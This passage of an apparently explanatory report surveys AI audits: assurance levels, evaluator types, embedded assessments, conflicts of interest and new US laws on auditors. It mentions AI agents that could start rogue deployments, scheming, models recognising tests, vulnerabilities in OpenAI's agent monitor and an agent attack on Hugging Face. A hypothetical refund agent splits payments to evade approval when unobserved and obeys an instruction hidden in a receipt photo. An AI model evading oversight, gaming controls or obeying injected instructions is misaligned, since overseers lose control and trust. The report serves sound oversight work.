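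METR could hardly have discovered this behaviour by reading a risk report, because a report contains only what the company already knows or suspects, while a test can produce something nobody expected. But one incident doesn't show how often the model would behave this way or whether the company's safeguards would stop it in normal use. METR's reviews address the overall risk, but with less direct evidence. Ideally, an evaluator would do both and check whether the risk report's argument still holds given the test results.

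Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily, and most evaluators could only use a model through the same interface as ordinary customers. A few government institutes had seen more, including models' reasoning and internal documents, but governments don't automatically get better access.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how deep an audit went. The levels differ in how long the auditor spends, what they can see and how well the audit could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor.

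| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests of several versions of a system, some internal information and a few interviews. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
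| 2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the insides of models, samples of training logs, records of computing power and interviews across the company. | Sloppy practice, and test results that the company selected because they were favourable | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision. | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
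| 4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in whose evidence the auditor relies on. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the company had followed its release procedure, and confirm that the model being examined was the one customers use.

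Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline because evaluators can already do it and it gives readers more than the company's own assessment. They count METR's review of the pilot sabotage report among the first examples. They propose level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers because mistakes about the most capable models could do more harm, which justifies a more expensive audit. They estimate, with what they describe as great uncertainty, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 cost several million dollars a year.

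In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with similar investment. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and could eventually support an agreement between the United States and China, which would not trust each other's claims.

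METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had several features of level 2, including interviews and extensive internal data. But METR studied one question, not the company's safety practices as a whole, and it didn't verify how Anthropic allocated its computing power. Real audits probably won't fit neatly into one level, so an auditor who uses the scale should state which level each part of the audit reached.

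### Why a deep audit may not mean a safe company

Like reasonable and limited assurance, the levels describe how sure an auditor is and don't specify how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues recognise that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose a level 4 audit confirms that one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a level 1 audit of another suggests a chance of one in a million. The first developer could advertise the higher level even though, if the second audit is even roughly correct, it is far more dangerous than the other.

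Some industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as about the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. A similar limit for AI would be much harder to apply, because nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe with much confidence. But even a rough limit would let two auditors tell whether they disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

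### Examining the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole. Besides the stolen models and unreleased versions mentioned earlier, Brundage and colleagues worry about parts that are safe separately but not together. For example, a model may be safe in a chat window but dangerous as part of an agent that can carry out a long series of actions.

Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned. Interviews can show whether staff follow the safety policy when a release is late.

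Evaluators have begun to do some of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Tests of public products would largely miss these risks. Bot Mutiny describes a separate three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hadn't verified this.

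An audit of a whole company needs a wide range of skills. Chiodo told Krywko that the audit team should have an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from several firms.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

Large audits take time, and models keep improving while the auditors work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% during an eleven-week study. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, about one doubling later. The review could still help readers judge whether Anthropic had applied its threshold properly, but it came too late to inform the decision to build or use those models in July.

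Brundage and colleagues propose examining different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would study governance and other slow-changing areas in depth at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes. A new model then wouldn't require an entirely new audit, because the auditor would already know how the company makes decisions and protects its computers.

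This would help most where auditors already know what to measure. Software can detect that a company has changed a filter, but it can't yet measure how likely a model is to resist human control. Cotra thinks that researchers won't develop standards for such questions if they have to rely on opaque judgments, and wants the evidence about risk to be public so that more people can examine it. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some of that evidence secret, because training details could help competitors build more capable models. Developers may therefore be least willing to publish the evidence that would be most useful for writing a standard.

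## Who sells AI assurance and how their methods differ

The six developers that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, though Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Almost any kind of firm could qualify. An accounting firm, a certification company and a nonprofit research group could each do work called an audit, using different evidence and different sources of funding.

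### Accounting firms and certifiers

The large accounting firms treat AI assurance as an extension of their work on accounts and company controls. Raconteur, a business magazine, reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing services to assess whether AI systems perform as intended. The firms' most extensive public record is their audits of online platforms, where they examined procedures more closely than algorithms.

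ISAE 3000, the rulebook these firms usually follow, allows two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, as Brown explains, someone else measures the system and the auditor checks the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor measures the system. At SmartLoan, the invented lender, an auditor might check the lender's own calculation of its approval gap in an attestation engagement, but would calculate the gap afresh in a direct one. The difference matters because an auditor who checks other people's tests relies on them to have chosen the right ones.

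Certification firms such as Schellman and BSI audit companies against published standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so it helps produce standards as well as selling certificates.

Schellman also issues SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's controls but provide little information about how an AI agent behaves. Accountants have begun to add technical tests to these reports. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, describes a new joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and includes quarterly retests of the agents.

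### Specialist algorithm auditors

BABL AI turns a law into criteria and then mostly checks the client's own tests, as it did for New York's hiring law, so its work is close to an attestation engagement.

ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, starts with the people a system affects. In a 2020 book chapter, O'Neil and Hanna Gunn describe an "ethical matrix", a grid with a row for each group of people and a column for each concern. The auditor fills in the cells to find out who could be harmed and how badly. The criteria therefore depend heavily on which groups the auditor thinks to include.

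Eticas has audited some systems without their owners' help. In 2022 it published an external audit of VioGén, the Spanish police tool that estimates a woman's risk of further violence from a partner. Eticas had no access to the tool, so it relied on public data and interviews with women who had been through the assessment process. An auditor in that position can learn things the owner's records leave out, but can't test the algorithm directly. Holistic AI sells both audits and software for governing AI systems, so its business depends partly on helping companies manage the systems that auditors examine.

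### Frontier evaluators

METR and Apollo Research study whether advanced models could escape human control or work against their developers. They take some of their criteria from developers' claims and thresholds, and the rest from their own ideas of what could go wrong.

METR combines its own tests with whatever the developer will show it. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where a conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see.

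METR's conclusions are written judgments rather than passes or fails. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that the agents four developers use internally "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This conclusion would be hard to fit into any of the standard opinions that accountants give.

Apollo Research mainly produces research. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its first priority is to understand whether and how "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, will arise. Evaluations now come second because, in Apollo's view, tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo also sells Watcher, a tool that blocks or records bad behaviour by coding agents.

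Both organisations are now moving inside the companies they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their jobs differ considerably:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
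- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR chooses what to investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
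- Goodfire, which studies the insides of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work is hard to call assurance, because assurance is for people outside the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

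Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help companies adopt Claude, so a large professional firm can also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a developer.

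### Groups that develop audit practice

Some organisations mainly work out how audits should be done. One is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage. He led policy research at OpenAI and was lead author on the paper that proposed AI Assurance Levels. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AVERI's purpose as advocating independent audits of frontier models. Brundage expects large customers and insurers to demand such audits even if governments don't.

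The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

### The providers compared

The table describes typical work by the organisations named in it. Individual contracts can differ.

| Provider | Source of criteria | Access | Main evidence | Form of conclusion | What is published | Who pays | Who checks its work |
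|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms (EY, KPMG) | Laws, frameworks or criteria written for the job | Records, staff and systems, as the contract or law allows | Documents, interviews, samples and some system tests | Opinion with reasonable or limited assurance | Platform audits, with redactions; other reports may be private | Audited company | Reviewers in the firm; professional bodies |
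| Certifiers (Schellman, BSI) | Published standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and staff | Documents, interviews and samples | Certificate granted or refused | Certificate and its scope; the full report normally goes to the client | Audited company | Accreditation bodies |
| Algorithm auditors (BABL AI) | Laws, which the auditor turns into criteria | Documents and test results from the client | The client's bias tests, which the auditor verifies | Result for each criterion and an opinion | Summary of results | Audited company | No compulsory outside reviewer |
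| Frontier evaluators (METR) | Developers' claims and thresholds; METR's own risk scenarios | Negotiated; may include unreleased models and interviews | Its own tests, company data and written answers | Reasoned judgment, with doubts stated | Reviews, with redactions | Donors; developers give free use of models | Colleagues and public critics |
| Developers of practice (AVERI) | Its own research | No particular system | Research and expert opinion | Recommendations | Papers | Donors, including AI company employees | Readers |

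### One refund agent, several audits

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent can refund up to €200 on its own, but a manager must approve anything larger. It has four faults:

- In 1% of refunds, the agent splits a payment of more than €200 into two smaller ones, so no manager sees it.
- It approves 96% of valid claims written in fluent English but only 88% of those in poor English.
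- A customer can hide an instruction in a photo of a receipt that tells the agent to pay. This works once in 20 attempts.
- The shop switched to a new version of the underlying model in June without repeating its tests, although its own policy requires them.

A certifier would probably find the missing tests, because it compares records with policies. It would ask the shop to correct the lapse and could then grant the certificate. It would have little reason to check whether the agent pays the right people.

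An accounting firm would test whether managers approve large refunds. A random sample of 25 refunds would have a 22% chance of including at least one of the split payments. But accountants also know how to search a whole ledger, and looking for two refunds on the same order would find most of them. The firm might then give a qualified opinion that the approval rule works except where the agent splits payments. It would probably miss the trick with the photo unless the contract included security testing.

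An algorithm auditor would look for unequal treatment, but not normally for fraud, and its verdict could depend on how it measured the inequality. The approval rate for people who write poor English is 92% of the rate for fluent writers, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the agent wrongly refuses 12% of their valid claims, against 4% for fluent writers, so they are three times as likely to lose money they are owed. An auditor could therefore pass the agent if it compared approval rates and fail it if it compared wrongful refusals.

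A frontier evaluator would probably decline the job, because a refund agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If it accepted, it would be well placed to find the trick with the photo, since sixty independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It would also want to know why the agent splits payments. It could raise the limit to €500 and see whether the agent stops splitting payments of €350, then tell the agent that managers review every payment and see whether its behavior changes. If the agent splits payments only when it thinks nobody will look, the same model might evade more important controls elsewhere. The evaluator might still conclude that the catastrophic risk is low, and would probably leave out the language gap.

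AVERI's work concerns frontier developers, so it would affect the shop only indirectly, for example if the shop refused to buy a model whose developer had no external audit. Of the services described here, the joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering comes closest to covering the agent itself, because it combines a review of controls with technical tests. The shop would still need to ask whether those tests include customers who write poor English.

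### Who is competent to audit AI

Accountants and certifiers base their claim to competence on how they work. They have rules on independence and evidence, and someone other than the lead auditor can review the file. These practices would help in auditing the refund agent, where the decisive evidence for one fault is in the shop's ledger and the decisive evidence for another is in its records.

They help less in judging whether a test was any good. Akber Datoo, who runs a consultancy on data and governance, told Raconteur that auditors have "a clear skills gap" in data science and algorithms. The magazine also cites a review in which Britain's audit regulator found that none of the six biggest accounting firms had a formal process for measuring how AI affected the quality of their own audits. The review covered the firms' use of AI tools, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would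 audit a client's AI.

Technical evaluators know more about how models behave and how tests go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. An auditor who had never worked with models might accept a clean result without suspecting either problem.

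But Apollo Research also argues there that how a company supervises a model can matter as much as the model's behaviour. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place where it uses the model, or staff may respond badly to a warning. Accountants and certifiers have examined controls of this kind for decades, so Apollo Research's argument for deeper access also supports including people with their skills.

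Technical skill doesn't guarantee good evaluations either. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often models create software vulnerabilities. Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

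Desai argues that neither a technical nor an assurance background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai also wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews, which would all benefit an accredited firm like Schellman. The argument about backgrounds is still convincing, partly because it limits what Schellman itself could claim. Brown, whose company competes for similar work, agrees that the firms best placed to do technical assurance often lack deep assurance training, and that firms with that training often lack the technical expertise.

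For the refund agent, a mixed team would find more than any one provider if its members shared their findings. The technical evaluator could use the accountant's list of split payments to decide which conversations to read first.

### Prices, funding and the size of the market

Britain has the best official figures on the market's size. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK government estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country and added about £1 billion to its economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it, so the total depends heavily on how much of the work of general consultancies and software companies counts as assurance. The government has since committed £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, according to Brown.

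Donors pay for much of the assurance work on frontier AI. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would cover about 70 level 2 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimated, though METR also plans to spend it on research and on investigating incidents. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million for a staff of 14. According to The Decoder, AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and could benefit if audits became common.

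The estimated cost of an audit is different from its market price. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and office space. METR takes no money from AI companies. Commercial auditors may find it hard to sell a similar service while donors fund others to provide it for free, and developers may not learn what a thorough audit costs until they have to buy one.

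### Ties to developers and to effective altruism

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on its client's fee, but donations have raised other doubts. Much of the money for AI safety has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has long been interested in catastrophic risks. Critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading AI companies.

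Some outside evaluators have personal connections to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

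Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. This is a serious weakness, but an accounting firm that Anthropic hired voluntarily would have it too.

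*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines who funds AI evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that judged oil companies. METR's own test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, and Bak-Coleman thinks these ties might fail that test.

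The post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions miss evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators may also lose future access if they are harsh, and no disclosure rule can remove that pressure. In its November study of Anthropic, METR disclosed more about employment than the conditions require, reporting that a team member had declined a job offer from the company.

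METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, once acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to limited donations from AI laboratory employees other than senior decision-makers. METR now can't accept donations from frontier company employees or made at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers still give METR a significant amount of free model use, which it discloses.

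Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this money came as unrestricted donations. The larger share from Anthropic employees might worry OpenAI more than the public. Publishing the shares doesn't make the money harmless, but it lets readers judge for themselves how much the donations matter.

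Evaluators who are close to developers would tend to be lenient, while those who already believe AI is likely to cause a catastrophe would tend to be severe. METR's November review of Anthropic doesn't clearly show either bias, since METR thought the company might have crossed its warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. One review can't rule out subtler influence, such as a habit of asking the questions that people in the same circle consider important and neglecting others.

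### Where too little is public to compare

Readers can compare the platform audits in some detail because EU law requires platforms to publish them. Most certificates don't allow this, since they show which standard the company met and which activities are covered, but not which records the certifier sampled. One certifier could check much more thoroughly than another, and the public couldn't tell from their certificates. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a reason to read them.

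Frontier evaluators publish more reasoning, but developers influence what they can include. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarises a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. OpenAI has also tried to shape assessments in advance. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles that it wants assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

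The terms vary even among evaluators working for the same developer. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

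Both evaluators can at least tell readers about these restrictions. Transluce also plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Once their reports appear, readers will be able to see that one team looked at training and another only at tests, so they can avoid mistaking different conclusions for a disagreement about the same evidence.

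## Laws and institutions that govern auditors before standards exist

In 2026, American lawmakers began to require audits of AI developers and to regulate the auditors before there was an agreed way to audit a frontier model. Each law or proposal uses something else in place of the missing standard.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Is an audit compulsory? | Who may do it | What the auditor compares the developer with |
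|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | An independent third party with technical expertise | The duties in the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in the US House | Yes, every year | An independent third party with technical expertise | The developer's own safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, risk assessment | Bill in the US House | Yes, at least every six months for the largest developers | An organisation with a federal licence | Whether the benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk |
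| California SB 813 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | No | An organisation that the state has designated | State law |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a registry due by 2029 | No | A registered auditor | State law |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Promised by six companies | Any external auditor or evaluator | The company's safety controls |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July, after it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic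 risk and follow it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

From 1 January 2028, the auditor will check each year whether the developer has complied with the Act and will assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

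In Illinois, the auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that no such standards exist for frontier models. There are no accepted tests or pass marks, but in American accounting "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established name for rules about how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report a conclusion. Accountants have similar rules for subjects other than company accounts. An auditor in Illinois could borrow these rules, as Brown recommends for AI assurance generally.

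Supporters of the law can also point out that auditing much of it requires no special standard. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their framework, and an auditor can check both deadlines by comparing dates. Auditors have 18 months between the signing and the first audits to work out their methods. According to LegiScan's summary, the state's emergency management agency will issue guidance, which would help if it covers audit methods.

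NetChoice's objection is stronger where the auditor has to judge quality. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". Suppose a developer reports nine incidents on time and the tenth two days late. One auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might not if the tenth incident was the theft of a model. The developer might also promise "thorough" tests for biological risks in its framework, and an auditor can't use rules about gathering evidence to decide how many tests that requires. Since the developer writes the framework, the auditor may also be checking compliance with a weak promise.

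### Two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, H.R. 9925, tries to address weak promises by adding a second review. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The first review under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A developer is large if its revenue is above $50 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor must use "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", so NetChoice's objection applies here too.

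An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, carries out the second review. The review covers only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally.

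Suppose a developer's framework says it will delay a release if the model gives beginners "substantial" help with making a pathogen. The compliance auditor checks that the developer ran the tests, sent the results to the right committee and delayed the release if the committee found substantial help. The IVO judges whether the tests were any good and whether the developer's idea of "substantial" is safe, so a developer could easily pass the compliance audit and fail the IVO's review.

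Unusually, the bill gives the IVO a criterion. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, an IVO that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% expects a loss of $50 billion and approves the safeguards. Another IVO that puts the chance at 3% expects a loss of $150 billion and rejects them. Nobody can measure either probability, so IVOs can weigh the same things and still disagree. The criterion also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and requires people who specialise in risk to estimate economic benefits.

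The bill's progress is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Licensing auditors who write their own tests

The FRONTIER Act sets no method for testing models, so each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. It would also explain how it would keep them up to date and make developers correct problems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on this.

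This way, the government doesn't have to choose one method while the science is immature. But two IVOs could get licences for tests of very different difficulty. One might fail a model if skilled testers get dangerous help in 1% of attempts, and another only if they get it in 5%. The bill lets developers choose their IVO, so many would probably prefer the second. The bill also calls for regulations on the minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could limit this problem by setting strict minimums.

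The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence in several situations, including when the IVO's plan is misleading or the IVO loses its independence.

First, an IVO loses its licence if changes in technology make its methods obsolete. This addresses a problem, since models quickly outgrow tests such as METR's. The regulations could take six months to write, and very large developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons would grow about thirtyfold in those 18 months, so tests that looked demanding in the application could be too easy by the first assessment. But if several IVOs relied on the same benchmark and models saturated it, they could all lose their licences at about the same time, leaving developers with none to hire.

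Second, an IVO loses its licence if the models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards. It keeps the licence if it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and the safeguards fell short because the developer didn't carry out that remedy.

The exception also gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable problem, so that they can later show they gave a warning. The bill partly counters this because an IVO must also judge the developer's response, however many problems it has listed. The developer must say within 14 days of the report what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.

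The threat of losing a licence for a wrong approval is weaker than it looks, because catastrophes are rare. A model with a 1% chance of causing one each year has about a 95% chance of causing none in five years. An IVO could wrongly approve such a model and keep a perfect record, unless the Under Secretary found the mistake another way.

The main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. There is a case for this immunity, because one catastrophe could cost more than all the IVOs in the country are worth, and few firms would accept that risk for an audit fee. But people harmed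 after a negligent assessment would get no compensation from the IVO.

### California's registers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The first, SB 813, is Chapter 179 of the year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. Virginia legislators also considered IVOs in HB 797.

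SB 813 would originally have also created a commission on AI standards and safety. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, IVOs could have assessed systems against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against the law. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August. The software trade association BSA, which welcomed the change, notes that they also removed the instructions to develop standards and made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO. California therefore kept the bill's rules for auditors but dropped most of the provisions on what auditors should measure. Under both laws as enacted, a "covered AI audit" assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

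AB 1405 limits who may sell such audits. According to CalMatters, the agency must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and only registered auditors may then offer or conduct covered audits. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. Its witness told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to financial statement auditors and called the bill "a good first step". OpenAI also supported both laws.

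A registry can be useful before standards exist, although the Chamber is right that a registration number is little evidence of an auditor's skill, and some customers will probably mistake it for a mark of quality. Today an auditor with a record of careless work can start again under another name, and nobody has a full list of who sells AI audits. A registry would give the state such a list and a place to collect complaints, and researchers could use it to compare how auditors work.

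Lau and colleagues report that California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo outside audits of child safety. These auditors will have to make the same kinds of choices as the auditor of the tutoring chatbot described earlier in this report.

### The accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The White House accord has the earliest deadlines and the fewest rules. By 31 December, the six companies are to hire their auditors, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that they also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The committee could be a useful reader of the audit because it can see what the company redacts. But the auditor may have little to report by then, since minimum standards for the controls are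 also due on 31 January.

The companies choose the auditor, the scope and the standards, and the accord has no penalty for breaking a promise. Any of the six companies could still require the disclosure and quality review that Desai wants in its own contract, without waiting for the government. Disclosure before the work starts would reveal, for example, that the auditor had helped design the controls it was about to examine.

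Anthropic has proposed its own AI safety bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered these terms weaker than those in the main bill in Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

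One argument against licensing evaluators is that few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a slow or badly run licensing office could exclude small research groups that find problems others miss. But without licences, the government has nothing to withdraw from a bad evaluator, and a developer could keep looking until it found a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements, though vague, would make that harder.

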